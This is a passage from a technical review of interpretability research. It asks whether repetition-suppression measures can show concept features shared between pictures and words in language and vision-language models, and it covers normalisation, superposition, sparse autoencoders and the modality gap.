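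The head that lowers the score of "John" attends far more to the second "John" at the end of training than it did at the low point, and its output has a much larger effect. If we measured only the model's output, we would miss this increase and conclude that repetition suppresses "John". Constructed network A also needed one component to subtract from the response of another, and these results show that ordinary training can produce such a subtraction. Here, though, the subtraction applies to the score of a word the model might write next, whereas a suppression experiment would measure the response to a word that has already appeared.

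The repeated word's representation also went from harmful to useful during training. Dahiya and Blondin replaced the residual stream at the second "John" in layers 3 to 5 of Pythia 160M with the one from a prompt without the repeat. This improved the gap between the names by 0.95 at the low point and worsened it by 4.12 in the fully trained model. Substituting random vectors of the same length had almost identical effects, so the experiment doesn't show what the representation encodes. Similar reversals occurred in two GPT-2 models and in OLMo-1B, though possibly through different mechanisms.

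### Heads that attend to repeated items

In *Which Attention Heads Are Like the Human Head?*, Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues (2026) gave 17 language models sequences such as "hat hat hat risk hat hat hat", where the correct next word is "risk". People had completed the same patterns with icons while researchers recorded their EEG. In Llama-3.1-70B, the researchers took the 20 attention heads whose outputs best matched the EEG and grouped them by where they directed their attention. Seven attended mostly to repeated items, like "hat", and nine to the odd one out, like "risk". The researchers then scored all 5,120 heads in the model by their similarity to each group.

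They also measured how well each head represents the abstract pattern. A head scores highly if its outputs are similar for all sequences of the form AAABAAA, whether they consist of English words, German words or symbols. Across heads, this score correlated with similarity to the repetition group (ρ = 0.45), and the two kinds of head were in overlapping layers. These results might suggest that the repetition heads help build the representation of the pattern.

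Removing the 130 heads most like the repetition group did not support this. Accuracy fell by 5.5 points, from 70.5% to 65.0%. In 73 later heads that represent the pattern well, the agreement between outputs in two answer formats rose slightly, from 0.401 to 0.427, and a classifier still identified the pattern every time. Because its score was already perfect before the removal, the classifier could have missed a small loss of information, and other heads may have supplied the same information. By comparison, removing 130 heads from similar layers that attend to the odd one out lowered accuracy by 15 points and the agreement by 0.060.

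Pinier and colleagues identify these repetition heads, which are not suppressed units, by their attention weights at the end of the prompt, where the model produces its answer. A large weight on the second "hat" means that the head takes more content from that position, but it doesn't measure whether any unit responded less to "hat" the second time. Testing for that would require comparing activations at the second "hat" with activations at "hat" in the same position after an unrelated word. The abstract pattern is also the same whether the repeated word is "hat" or "dog", so it isn't a concept like *dog*.

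The study also gives a reason not to infer a component's function from its resemblance to the brain. Across the 17 models, a head's similarity to the EEG had almost no correlation with its estimated effect on the correct answer (mean ρ = 0.017). Removing the most brain-like heads did more damage than removing random ones in 15 of the 17 models, but much less than removing the heads with the largest estimated effects. The comparison used only eight patterns and one group-averaged EEG measure, so other brain measures might predict function better.

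### Repetition and context in vision-language models

Researchers have studied repetition in vision-language models mainly as a fault in the text the models generate. In *Uncovering Uncontrolled Repetition Through Residual Stream Dynamics*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) examined loops in the output of InstructBLIP, Qwen2.5-VL-3B and LLaVA-1.5-7B. Some loops were triggered by images and others by text. They compared what each layer added to the residual stream at matching points in successive repetitions, and found traces of the loops in early layers. Weakening selected parts of the residual stream at one early layer reduced the rate of looping by 57% on average.

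The comparison uses the absolute size of each change, so it can't distinguish increases from decreases. The repeated content is also the model's own text. An image can start the loop, but the model is never shown a concept first as a picture and then as a word.

The closest test of the word-then-image order is still Song and colleagues' work on Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3. An instruction about shape raised each object's projection on its own shape, and the effect was stronger for shape than for colour. They report raw differences in projection rather than proportions of a baseline, so their results can't be converted into a suppression index.

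The one decrease they found was in projections on shapes absent from the image, which were lower with the instruction about shape than with the instruction about colour. They interpret this as active suppression, but the decrease could arise because they subtracted the average for all objects when calculating each shape's direction. If the six shapes are equally common and equally far from the overall average, their directions add up to zero, and so do any object's six projections. If the projection on "heart" rises by 5, the other five must then fall by 1 on average, even if no separate process suppresses them.

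The changes affect the models' answers. Researchers froze the image tokens of the object in question from a certain layer onwards, so that later layers could not alter them. The model became less confident in the correct answer, even when freezing began in the last few layers. Adding a shape or colour direction to that object's tokens changed the model's confidence much more than adding it to another object's tokens.

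Some of what text adds to an image is unrelated to the object's identity. Song and colleagues found a direction that marks an object as the one the question is about. In Qwen2.5-VL, adding or subtracting this direction changed about 60% of correct answers in a counting task and nearly all in two others. Directions calculated from simple drawings also worked on photographs, and a direction from one task usually worked in another.

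This is a problem for a test that presents the word "dog" before a photograph of a dog. The word could change the image tokens by marking the dog as relevant to the text, and a researcher could mistake that change for the effect of a shared dog feature.

### Priming across languages

Researchers have already used priming to look for shared representations of grammar, rather than concepts, in language models. In people, structural priming makes a speaker more likely to use a passive sentence, for example, after hearing one, even if the two sentences have different content. When this happens between a bilingual person's two languages, psychologists often infer that the person represents the structure in a form common to both.

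Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2023) applied this inference to five XGLM and two PolyLM models in *Structural Priming Demonstrates Abstract Grammatical Representations in Multilingual Language Models*. They gave each model a sentence in one language and calculated the probabilities of two versions of a sentence in another, such as "the chef gives a hat to the swimmer" and "the chef gives the swimmer a hat". In their illustration, which uses English for both sentences, these probabilities are 0.04 and 0.01 after a sentence with the "to" structure, and 0.03 and 0.02 after one with the other structure. The "to" version's share of the total is therefore 0.04/0.05 = 0.8 after the matching structure and 0.03/0.05 = 0.6 after the other, a difference of 0.2.

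Like the suppression index, this measure compares responses to the same target after two different contexts, but it uses the model's output, and the expected effect is an increase in probability. The researchers replicated eight human experiments, and the table shows how many of the seven models had a significant effect in each.

| Languages | Structure | Models with significant priming |
|---|---|---|
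| Dutch → English | "gives a hat to her" / "gives her a hat" | 6 of 7 |
| English → Dutch | same | 7 of 7 |
| Dutch → English | "the scarf of the boy" / "the boy's scarf" | 7 of 7 |
| Spanish → English | active / passive | 4 of 7 |
| German → English | "gives a hat to her" / "gives her a hat" | 1 of 7 |
| English → German | same | 2 of 7 |
| Greek → English | active / passive | 5 of 7 |
| Polish → English | active / passive | 4 of 7 |

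The Greek result suggests that priming depends on training in the language, since the two models that showed no priming were the PolyLM models, which had no Greek in their training data. The Dutch and Polish results suggest otherwise. Michaelov and colleagues list four XGLM models as having no training in either language, yet all four showed priming from English to Dutch, and three showed it from Polish to English. Stray Dutch or Polish text in the training data might explain this, as might surface similarities, since Dutch shares much of its vocabulary and word order with English and German. In either case, priming alone is weak evidence that a model has learned a common abstract structure.

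Even in a model that knows both languages well, priming shows only that information about structure passes from one to the other. The model could represent each language separately and have a learned connection between the two representations. It could also represent a picture and a word this way.

*Beetle* (2026) later replicated the priming of possessives in Dutch–English models, including some trained on far less text than usual. The effect was clearly significant in all but one model. *Patterns of Priming in Production* (2026) examines whether structural priming in text that models generate is accompanied by similar words and meanings. If it is, repeated structure will be hard to separate from repeated content. *Towards Human Cognition* (2025) adds images to the test, but the repeated element is still sentence structure.

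Priming can also change where a model processes something. *A Study of Crosslinguistic Influence in Language Models* (2026) located units associated with grammar and found that a prime in another language moved their peak concentration into the deepest layers, mainly 10 and 11. If a concept feature moved the same way, a researcher recording only a middle layer could see the response to a repeated word fall even though the model represented the concept just as strongly a few layers later.

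## Which assumptions about comparing activations fail in artificial networks?

A suppression index compares the sizes of two responses, so it is informative only if a given size means the same thing in both. This is a reasonable assumption for neurons, because a firing rate can't go below zero and ten spikes a second is the same rate whatever the neighbouring cells are doing. In artificial networks, activations can often be negative, and what a given value means often depends on the activations of other units. Better measurement can fix some of the resulting problems, but not all of them.

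### A smaller vector can hold more of a concept

fMRI pools the activity in a voxel. The closest equivalent in a network is the norm of an activation vector, which is its length (the square root of the sum of its squared entries). Suppose the vector for the word "dog" has two components, one for the concept *dog* and one for everything else. After a picture of a teapot they are 3 and 4, so the norm is √(9 + 16) = 5. After a picture of a dog they are 3.5 and 2, so the norm is √(12.25 + 4) ≈ 4.03. The norm has fallen by 19%, but the dog component has risen by 17%.

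Activation vectors in real models have thousands of entries, and a few of them can account for nearly all of the norm. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) describes earlier work that found a small set of dimensions, the same for every input, with magnitudes thousands of times the median. For example, if a vector has 3,584 entries, one equal to 1,000 and the rest equal to 1, its norm is about 1,001.8. If all the other entries fell to 0, the norm would drop by less than 0.2%.

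Large vectors also tend to appear where there is little to represent. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) describes earlier findings of image tokens with unusually high norms in uninformative parts of pictures, and *SinkPruner* (2026) finds them mostly in repetitive areas. Inside decoder models, *See What You Are Told* (2025) examined image tokens that attract a lot of attention but are unrelated to the word the model is processing. These tokens had massive activations in the same dimensions as the first token of the sequence, the attention sink, while relevant image tokens did not. Recording norms at the image tokens could therefore measure mostly background.

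Projecting the vector onto a direction for *dog* solves this problem. In the two-component example, the projection correctly rises from 3 to 3.5. Direction also seems to carry most of the information, since *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) reports that the residual stream varies between prompts mainly in direction, not magnitude. But the researcher has to find the dog direction first, using data other than the suppression trials. Otherwise selection could inflate the effect, as it may have in the nine-condition study.

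### A unit's scale depends on the other units

Suppose the dog component stays at 3 while the other component grows from 4 to 6. If the network scales every vector to length 1, as CLIP does with its outputs, the dog component falls from 3/5 = 0.60 to 3/√45 ≈ 0.45. The suppression index is about 0.25, although the dog component was unchanged before scaling.

Decoder models do something similar before each attention step and each multilayer perceptron. Li, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *The Unseen Bias*, give the two usual formulas. For a vector x with D entries,

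RMSNorm(x) = g · x / √(‖x‖²/D + ε)

LayerNorm(x) = g · (x − mean(x)) / √(variance(x) + ε) + b

Here g and b hold a learned multiplier and a learned constant for each entry, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Ignoring g and ε, RMSNorm scales the vector to length √D. LayerNorm first subtracts the average entry, so it can change an entry's sign. For example, (3, 4, 2) and (3, 7, 2) both start with 3, but if g is 1 and b is 0, LayerNorm turns them into roughly (0, 1.22, −1.22) and (−0.46, 1.39, −0.93).

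The suppression index is a ratio, so a fixed difference in scale cancels out. For example, multiplying all of a unit's activations by ten doesn't change its index. The scaling in RMSNorm and LayerNorm doesn't cancel, because it depends on the rest of the vector, which changes with the picture.

Most current models normalise the copy of the residual stream that each layer reads but do not rescale the stream itself, so its norm tends to grow with depth, as Li and colleagues explain. A dog component of 3 might therefore be a large share of the vector in layer 2 but a small share in layer 30.

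A researcher can fix this problem by comparing activations within one layer and reporting the projection both before and after normalisation. If only the normalised projection falls, the next component does receive a weaker dog signal. But other content in the vector caused the drop, so the drop is not evidence that the picture and the word share a feature.

### Zero is often a convention

A firing rate of zero means that a neuron is silent. Some network units also have a natural zero, because a function replaces their negative values with 0. But entries in the residual stream and projections onto a direction can be positive or negative. If a response goes from −2 to −3, the index is (−2 + 3)/(−2) = −0.5, which looks like enhancement although the value has fallen. If it goes from 0.1 to −0.1, the index is 2, or 200% suppression.

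Even when both responses are positive, the index depends on where zero is. A fall from 10 to 7 gives 0.3. Subtracting 5 from both responses gives 5 and 2, and an index of 0.6. Shen, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *VL-SAE*, had to choose a zero when they built a sparse autoencoder for images and text. Each of its features starts with an activation of

2 − √(2 − 2 cos θ)

where θ is the angle between the input and the feature's weights, and the autoencoder then keeps only the largest activations. The initial 2 is there to prevent negative values. If repetition lowered the cosine from 0.5 to 0, a feature that stayed among the largest would fall from 1 to 0.59, for an index of 0.41. Calculated from the cosine itself, the index would be 1.

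The usual remedy is to estimate the zero point from data. In *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026) measure how long a feature's signal lasts by subtracting its average projection over all tokens, then dividing by how far the projection rises above that average when the feature is active. A suppression index could work the same way. Suppose "dog" has a projection of 10 after a teapot and 7 after a dog, and other words average 4. The index is then (10 − 7)/(10 − 4) = 0.5, and it stays the same if a constant is added to every projection. It still depends on the comparison words. If they were all animal words and averaged 6, the index would be 3/4 = 0.75.

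#### Rotating the axes

Which units appear suppressed also depends on the basis, the set of axes for the network's vectors. *SliceGPT* (Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues, 2024) proves that you can rotate the residual stream of a transformer that uses RMSNorm without changing its output. A rotation preserves lengths, and RMSNorm's scaling depends only on length, once you move the multipliers g into the next set of weights. It is then enough to rotate everything that writes to the residual stream and reverse the rotation in everything that reads from it. Models with LayerNorm need rewriting first, because subtracting the mean treats one direction specially, as *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) explains.

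Suppose two units have activations (2, 4) after an unrelated picture and (1, 4) after a repeat. The table shows what happens if we rotate the axes by 45°.

| Unit | After unrelated picture | After repeat | Suppression index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original unit 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Original unit 2 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Rotated unit 1 | 4.24 | 3.54 | 0.17 |
| Rotated unit 2 | 1.41 | 2.12 | −0.50 |

The two versions of the model give identical answers to every input. In the first version, one unit is suppressed and the other is unaffected. In the second, one unit is mildly suppressed and the other is enhanced.

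This freedom doesn't extend to the units inside a multilayer perceptron, because a nonlinear function acts on each of them separately. Even in the residual stream, training seems to give the original axes some significance. De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, paired each unit in one language model with the most closely correlated unit in another, then measured the correlation on new sentences. The average was 0.27 with the original axes and 0.25 after a random rotation. The original axes did better in all 12 pairs of models and matched human fMRI responses slightly better. However, they fell well short of the best rotation the researchers could find.

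A single entry of the residual stream is only a little more meaningful than a random direction. The projection onto a dog direction stays the same if the residual stream and the direction are rotated together. A suppression experiment should use concept directions like this one, or the units of a multilayer perceptron.

### One unit can carry several concepts

A network may represent more features than it has dimensions, which researchers call superposition. Some feature directions must then overlap, because a space can hold only as many mutually perpendicular directions as it has dimensions. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains that reading out one feature therefore also picks up any active features that overlap with it. Polysemantic units, which respond to several features, don't prove superposition, because perpendicular features can also produce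 them when rotated away from the units' axes.

Overlap between feature directions can produce suppression without any change in the feature of interest. Suppose a two-dimensional layer represents *dog*, *lead* and *teapot* with directions 120° apart, so the cosine between any two is −0.5. If *dog* alone is active, with a strength of 4, the projection onto the dog direction is 4. If an earlier picture of a dog also activates *lead* with a strength of 2, the projection becomes 4 + 2 × (−0.5) = 3. The suppression index is then 0.25, although *dog* is as strong as before. If the *dog* and *lead* directions were 60° apart, the projection would rise to 5.

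Overlapping directions seem to matter in vision-language models. In *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models*, Savietto, Campbell and colleagues (2026) found directions for colours, and for combinations of colour and shape, in Qwen2.5-VL, InternVL2.5 and Gemma 3. Where the directions were more similar, the models made more mistakes or were less confident on tasks such as finding one object among several. This is only a correlation, but swapping one direction for another changed what colour the models reported, so the directions themselves do affect behaviour.

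Projection alone can't eliminate interference. Shi and colleagues describe two features stored in a single dimension. As the features become rarer, a decoder that sets negative values to 0 can recover both almost perfectly, while any linear readout misses at least half of each feature's variance. The nonlinear decoder does this partly by shrinking the values it recovers, which is a problem for a method that compares their sizes.

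#### Features that switch

Sparse autoencoders are meant to separate overlapping features, but they can themselves create apparent suppression. When researchers train a larger dictionary, one feature often splits into several narrower ones. In feature absorption, a specific feature activates in place of a general one. In an example from *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a feature for words that start with S doesn't activate on "short" because a separate feature for "short" does.

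Suppose a dictionary contains one feature for dogs and another for photographed dogs. After a picture of a teapot, the word "dog" activates the general feature at 5. After a photograph of a dog, the word activates the narrower feature at 5 and the general one at 0. The general feature then has a suppression index of 1, which means complete suppression, but the vector contains as much *dog* as it did after the teapot. *C²R* (2026) describes splitting and absorption as shifts of activation between features that leave the total reconstruction unchanged.

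Many autoencoders keep only the k largest activations for each token, so a feature can also drop to 0 because another one becomes more active. With k = 2, the autoencoder keeps both an activation of 5 for *noun* and one of 4 for *dog*. If the picture also activates *photograph* at 4.5, *dog* drops to 0.

*Interpreting Video Representations with Spatio-Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (Dokme and Vishwanath, 2026) measured how consistently features fire when the input barely changes. The study trained autoencoders on an image model's activations for video clips, keeping 64 of 6,144 features active for each patch. The correlation between activations in consecutive frames averaged 0.435 in the original model and 0.277 in the autoencoder, a drop of 36%. A feature for a hand pushing an object might fire in frame 3, disappear in frame 4 and return in frame 6. A researcher who treated frames 3 and 4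 as a first presentation and a repeat would report complete suppression.

Training the autoencoder to give neighbouring frames similar codes raised the correlation to 0.299. A stronger version with a hierarchical dictionary reached 0.462, but its reconstructions were less accurate. In a suppression experiment, an autoencoder trained to keep its codes similar between presentations could hide real suppression.

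A better check is a linear probe, a classifier trained to find a direction for a named concept. If the probe still responds strongly to "dog", the autoencoder's dog feature is inactive, and another active feature points in a similar direction to the probe, the autoencoder has probably switched to that other feature. Probes can detect most false suppression caused by such switches. They don't solve interference, because a linear probe is also a projection.

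### Activations depend on what came before

Neuroimaging researchers assume that, once they have corrected for slow drift, equal responses at different times mean the same thing. In a language model, however, activations change systematically along a sequence. *Priors in Time* (Lubana, Rager and colleagues, 2025) estimated, at each position, the dimensionality of two models' activations, which is roughly the number of independent ways they vary between texts. This dimensionality grew steadily with position, whereas it hardly changed in an artificial signal with constant statistics.

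They also tried to reconstruct each activation from the activations at earlier positions. A context of 500 tokens explained up to 80% of its variance, though some of this would happen by chance because 500 vectors span many directions. Standard sparse autoencoders instead assume that features at different positions are independent and that every position needs about the same number. Lubana and colleagues prove that if an autoencoder is allowed too few features for the dimensionality of the activations, it must sometimes use different features for nearly identical activations. Features should therefore switch more often later in a sequence, where the dimensionality is higher.

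If all the pictures take up the same number of tokens, the word's position stays constant. The content of the context is harder to control because the experiment varies it.

#### Predictable and novel parts

Lubana and colleagues propose splitting each activation into two nearly perpendicular parts. An attention step calculates the predictable part from earlier positions, and a sparse autoencoder encodes the remaining, novel part. In Gemma-2-2B, the predictable part made up 74–81% of the reconstruction by norm but explained only 11–17% of the variance, while the novel part explained 64–66%. An activation's total size therefore mostly reflects the predictable part, which varies less.

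Repetition could reduce only the novel part. Here are made-up projections of the word "dog" onto a dog direction.

| Picture before "dog" | Predictable part | Novel part | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teapot | 1 | 6 | 7 |
| Dog | 5 | 2 | 7 |
| Suppression index | −4 | 0.67 | 0 |

The total shows no suppression, but the novel part falls by two-thirds. This resembles the prediction account of repetition suppression, except that here the researcher does the subtraction, and the model may have no component whose activation is 2.

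The novel part is also almost certain to drop whenever the context predicts the word. This drop doesn't require a shared feature, because a separate feature for the picture could supply the prediction, as in constructed network A. The split therefore makes suppression easier to find, but we still can't infer a shared concept from it.

Lubana and colleagues tested the method only on text. They assume that the novel parts at different positions are independent, but acknowledge that this may not be true. Luo and colleagues object that the method adds about a billion parameters, while their own adds one number per feature and reconstructs activations more accurately for the same training budget.

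Luo and colleagues' results also suggest that repetition is likely to increase a response. After a feature fired in Pythia-160M or Gemma-2-2B, the activations at later tokens stayed more aligned with its direction than usual. The effect lasted longer in ordinary documents than in sequences of unrelated sentences. When they used a feature's activation at one token to help reconstruct the next, the fitted weights were mostly positive, so the earlier activation added to the later one. The same happens in constructed network C, whose index is negative. However, they didn't isolate words that repeat a concept.

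Features can also stay active after they stop being relevant. *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) joined four unrelated texts and found that some features from earlier texts kept firing in later ones. This is another reason to run each trial in its own sequence.

#### When a direction changes its meaning

A direction that represents a concept in one context may not do so in another. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) found a direction in Gemma 3 27B that separated true answers from false ones. They then replayed conversations in which a model discussed its own consciousness or claimed to be a god. By the end, false answers about the conversation's topic projected more strongly onto the "factual" direction than true ones did. The projections of answers to general science questions stayed roughly the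 same.

The researchers had tried to prevent this by including examples in which they told the model to give the opposite of the right answer. Factuality is more abstract than *dog* and may depend more on context. But if a picture of a dog had a similar effect on the *dog* direction, a lower projection could mean that the model now represents *dog* along a different direction. Fitting a new direction in each context would reveal this change, but the researcher would then be comparing strengths along two directions that may not share a scale.

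### Hundreds of image tokens against one word

When a picture precedes a word, the suppression index compares responses to words only with other responses to words, so differences between the modalities don't directly affect it. Those differences matter when the word comes first and the researcher measures the response to the picture, or when the aim is to check that a feature responds to both pictures and words.

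Savietto and colleagues used images of 448 by 448 pixels, each of which became 256 tokens in all three of their models. The word "dog" is usually one or two tokens. Suppose 60 of the image tokens cover a dog and each has a projection of 4 on the dog direction, while the other 196 have a projection of 0 and the word has a projection of 5. The image's total response is then 240, or 48 times the word's. Its average is 0.94, less than a fifth of the word's, and its maximum is 4.

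Shen and colleagues average over all the tokens of each modality, which dilutes the signal from a small object. Some image tokens carry almost no information about the image. *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* (2026) identifies a small group that are nearly the same across images, with similarities above 0.95. Averaging only over the tokens that cover the object, and using the same tokens in both conditions, avoids most of the problem.

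The number of tokens also affects attention. If 256 image tokens and 4 earlier text tokens all match a query equally well, the image gets 98% of their combined weight. A teapot picture of the same size would get the same share, so it is a fairer baseline than no picture.

#### Different lengths

Image tokens also have much larger norms than text tokens when they enter the language model. Li and colleagues measured the average norms in four models.

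| Model | Image tokens | Text tokens |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 40.0 | 1.08 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 56.9 | 0.86 |
| KimiVL | 4.8 | 0.85 |
| GLM-4.1V | 4.6 | 0.80 |

The same update turns a long vector less than a short one. If a layer adds a perpendicular update of length 1 to each token, a text token of length 1.08 turns by 43° and an image token of length 40 by 1.4°. Li and colleagues found that image tokens did change direction more slowly from layer to layer, especially in models where the norms of image and text tokens differed most. A word may therefore affect a later picture less than a picture affects a later word, whether or not the two share a feature, so comparing the two orders would not be a fair test.

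Cosine similarity ignores vector length, so it can work across modalities even when image and text activations differ in length. *LatentLens* (Krojer, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) used it to match image tokens with words from full sentences. Across 15 models, an AI judge found that the closest words gave an interpretable description of 68% of image tokens. The figures were 32% and 24% for older methods, which compare image tokens with the model's input or output vocabulary, respectively. Image tokens in the early layers most resembled text tokens from the middle layers (about 8 to 16), so comparing the two modalities at the same layer could miss a match.

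#### The modality gap

In CLIP's common space, images and texts occupy separate regions, even though training brings matching pairs together. This separation is called the modality gap. Suppose the first axis represents *dog*, and the gap is 12 units along the second. A picture of a dog is at (2, 6), a picture of a teapot at (0, 6), the word "dog" at (2, −6) and the word "teapot" at (0, −6). On a slightly misaligned dog direction with weights (0.8, 0.6), the teapot picture scores 3.6 and the word "dog" scores −2. Subtracting each modality's average removes the gap, so both forms of *dog* score 0.8 and both forms of *teapot* score −0.8.

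In real models, image and text embeddings differ by more than a constant offset. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Compromise*, found that subtracting each modality's average reduced the distance between the centres of the image and text regions by 97%, from 0.686 to 0.020. Matching images and texts were still far apart, with an average cosine of about 0.32 (an angle of around 72°). *Closing the Modality Gap Aligns Group-Wise Semantics* (2026) argues instead that the gap is close to a constant vector. Its measurements show that the distance between matching pairs hardly varies, but pairs can be equally far apart in different directions, so a constant distance doesn't establish a constant vector.

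Other attempts to remove the gap have had mixed results. In *When Modality Gap Reduction Fails* (2026), subtracting the averages changed CLIP's accuracy by −4.2 to +4.1 points, depending on the dataset. *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision-Language Embeddings* (2026) found that shifting the averages left the two distributions separate. A method that assumes shared concepts have equal energy in both modalities merged them but was worse at retrieving matches. *One Geometry, Different Outcomes* (2026) warns that "gap removal" covers several operations, and that evidence for one doesn't automatically apply to another.

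Individual units favour one modality too. In *Beyond Cross-Modal Alignment*, Yan, Cui and colleagues (2026) score each unit in CLIP's common space by the image's share of its total activation for matching image-text pairs. A unit with an activation of 3 for the image and 1 for the text scores 0.75. They call a unit cross-modal if its score is within one standard deviation of the average. Because scores in CLIP lean towards images, a unit can count as cross-modal and still respond more strongly to images than to text.

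Subtracting average activations and ignoring vector length can correct for differences in offset and scale, but they can't make the two modalities comparable if *dog* has one direction in images and another in text.

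## What do direct tests show about shared image and text features?

Researchers can check whether a model uses the same direction for *dog* in images and text. They can do this without repetition by giving the model a picture of a dog and the word *dog* in separate runs, comparing the activations, and then changing one activation to see how the output changes.

So far, these tests support partial sharing. Many units respond to both pictures and words, but there is much less evidence that a concept has the same direction in both modalities, or that the direction has the same effect in both.

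### Units that respond to pictures and words

The CLIP units that Goh and colleagues described in 2021 are the best-known candidates for concept features. They are called "multimodal neurons", but all of them are in the image encoder, so they show less than the name suggests. The "Spider-Man" unit responds to photographs of spiders, drawings of the character and images of the word "spider", but the same word given as text input goes through CLIP's separate text encoder. Goh and colleagues set the text encoder aside because training makes the two encoders agree, which they found less interesting, but this agreement is what matters most for a test of concept features.

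Written words can dominate how CLIP classifies a picture. With "iPod" written eight times across a photograph of a meerkat, CLIP gave "iPod" a probability of 95.5% and "meerkat" 0.2%. But the writing changes the activations of many units at once, so the example doesn't show which units cause the error.

The units also respond to things associated with their main concept. A unit for Barack Obama fires weakly for Michelle Obama, and a unit for yellow fires for the written words "banana" and "lemon". Goh and colleagues warn that people may overinterpret the term "concept neuron", and compare the units to topic features in language models. A dog unit of this kind would probably also respond to a dog lead.

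A search for single units can miss concepts too. OpenAI's announcement article, *Multimodal neurons*, reports that CLIP could often recognise photographs taken in San Francisco, although the researchers never found a San Francisco unit. They suspected that the information lay along a direction or in some more complex structure.

Later work studied language models that receive images, where a unit can respond to both image tokens and real text tokens. *Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers* (2023) found units that responded to the content of images in a transformer trained only on text. Changing their activations could remove concepts from the model's captions. Images and text can share units without joint training, since the image can arrive in a form that existing text units respond to.

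Xu, Lan and colleagues (2025), in *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models*, tried to count such units among all 352,256 in the multilayer perceptrons of LLaVA-1.5 7B, using 23,000 images with detailed descriptions. For each unit, they took the 50 image–text pairs that activated it most and scaled its activations from 0 to 10. A pair counted as multimodal if more than four image tokens exceeded 2 and more than two text tokens exceeded 3. If over 80% of a unit's pairs were of one type, they assigned the unit to that type with high confidence. By this standard, 5.5% of the units were multimodal, 5.4% visual and 14.2% textual, and 5.7% responded weakly to both. The other 69% had no clear type. Multimodal units were more common in late layers.

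The count may be too high, because each text was in the same input sequence as the picture it described. Attention could have carried the picture's content to the word "doughnuts", so a unit that responds only to content from the picture would look multimodal. Running the text without the picture would rule this out. The criterion also doesn't require a unit to respond to the same content in both modalities, so one that responded to neckties in pictures and commas in text would qualify. Xu and colleagues report that the two responses usually matched in meaning, but they judged this from examples. They also had GPT-4o describe what each multimodal unit responds to, then predicted the unit's activations from the description. The predictions had an average correlation of only 0.235 with the real activations.

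#### Scores for whole sets of features

Yan, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *The Multi-Faceted Monosemanticity in Multimodal Representations*, scored each CLIP feature by the image's share of its total activation and concluded that most features were cross-modal. They counted a feature as cross-modal if its score fell within one standard deviation of the mean. This almost guarantees their result, since 68% of the scores in a bell-shaped distribution fall in that range, whatever the features represent. The two cross-modal features they show responded to people doing activities and to outdoor scenes, which are much broader concepts than *dog*.

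When Yan and colleagues removed the image-dominated features, the probability of the correct gender label for a photograph fell from 0.834 to 0.785, compared with 0.815 when they removed random features. Removing the text-dominated features lowered the probability of the correct label for a text from 0.709 to 0.639, compared with 0.699 for random features. Both effects are small but larger than those of removing random features. The researchers did not remove the cross-modal features, so the experiment doesn't show what those contribute.

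Cornet, Besançon and Le Borgne (2025) measured how well features in one encoder match those in another in *Explaining How Visual, Textual and Multimodal Encoders Share Concepts*. They trained separate sparse autoencoders on 21 encoders and gave the encoders matching photographs and captions. For each feature, they found the most closely correlated feature in another encoder, then averaged these correlations, giving more weight to more active features.

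In the last layers, the average correlation from CLIP's image encoder to its text encoder was 0.220. From DinoV2, trained only on images, to BERT, trained only on text, it was 0.216. From text to image, CLIP's average was higher, at 0.255 against 0.136. So a good part of the correlation doesn't depend on training the encoders together. Any model that detects dogs in photographs will correlate with any model that detects "dog" in their captions, so the correlation shows that the encoders detect the same things in the data, but not that they represent them in the same way.

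This method can also understate sharing. Cornet and colleagues recorded activations before the linear map into CLIP's common space, but shared directions are most likely in that space. Also, if the image autoencoder has one feature for dogs while the text autoencoder splits dogs into three features, none of the three will correlate strongly with the image feature.

### One dictionary for both modalities

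An image and a text can activate the same direction in CLIP's shared space, but ordinary sparse autoencoders trained on both often learn separate features for images and text. *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision-Language Embeddings* argues that the autoencoder may cause this split. Many dictionaries can reconstruct the same activations, so choosing between them requires a criterion besides reconstruction.

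The study proposes that a shared concept has equal energy in both modalities. The energy of a feature is its average squared activation, so for a feature with activation z,

average of z² over images = average of z² over texts

Suppose a dog feature has an activation of 4 for 10% of photographs and 0 for the rest. Its energy is 0.1 × 4² = 1.6. If the feature is shared, its energy for captions should also be 1.6.

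The researchers built this preference into an "aligned" autoencoder by changing what it learns to minimise:

loss = ordinary loss − β × average cosine between the codes of matching images and captions

A code is the list of feature activations for one input. The weight β was around 0.0001, small enough that reconstruction hardly suffered.

#### Is equal energy the right test?

The equal-energy assumption is weaker than the training rule. A feature that had an activation of 4 for 10% of photographs, all of dogs, and for 10% of captions, all about teapots, would have equal energy but represent nothing shared. The training rule avoids this because it rewards the autoencoder for using the same features for both members of a matching pair. Much of what the study attributes to equal energy therefore comes from the matching pairs.

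A shared concept can also have unequal energy for images and captions, because captions omit much of what a photograph shows. If dogs appear in 10% of photographs but only 5% of captions mention them, a perfect dog feature has an energy of 1.6 for images and 0.8 for captions.

The researchers tested their method on artificial data with known features, scoring how well the activity of the learned features matched that of the true ones. When the shared features had identical directions in both modalities, the aligned autoencoder scored 0.52 and the ordinary one scored 0.29. When the directions differed, both scored about 0.82, so the aligned autoencoder's extra term did not lower the score. This is a useful control against inventing shared features, although 0.52 is still far from full recovery.

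They then trained both kinds of autoencoder on a million embeddings from each of six two-encoder models. The table shows two of their measures. The ratio compares how much shared features and single-modality features each contribute to the match between images and captions. The loss of recall measures how much worse the model became at finding matching pairs after the researchers removed the single-modality features.

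| Model | Ratio, ordinary → aligned | Loss of recall, ordinary → aligned |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP (ViT-B/32) | 0.33 → 4.23 | 0.224 → 0.125 |
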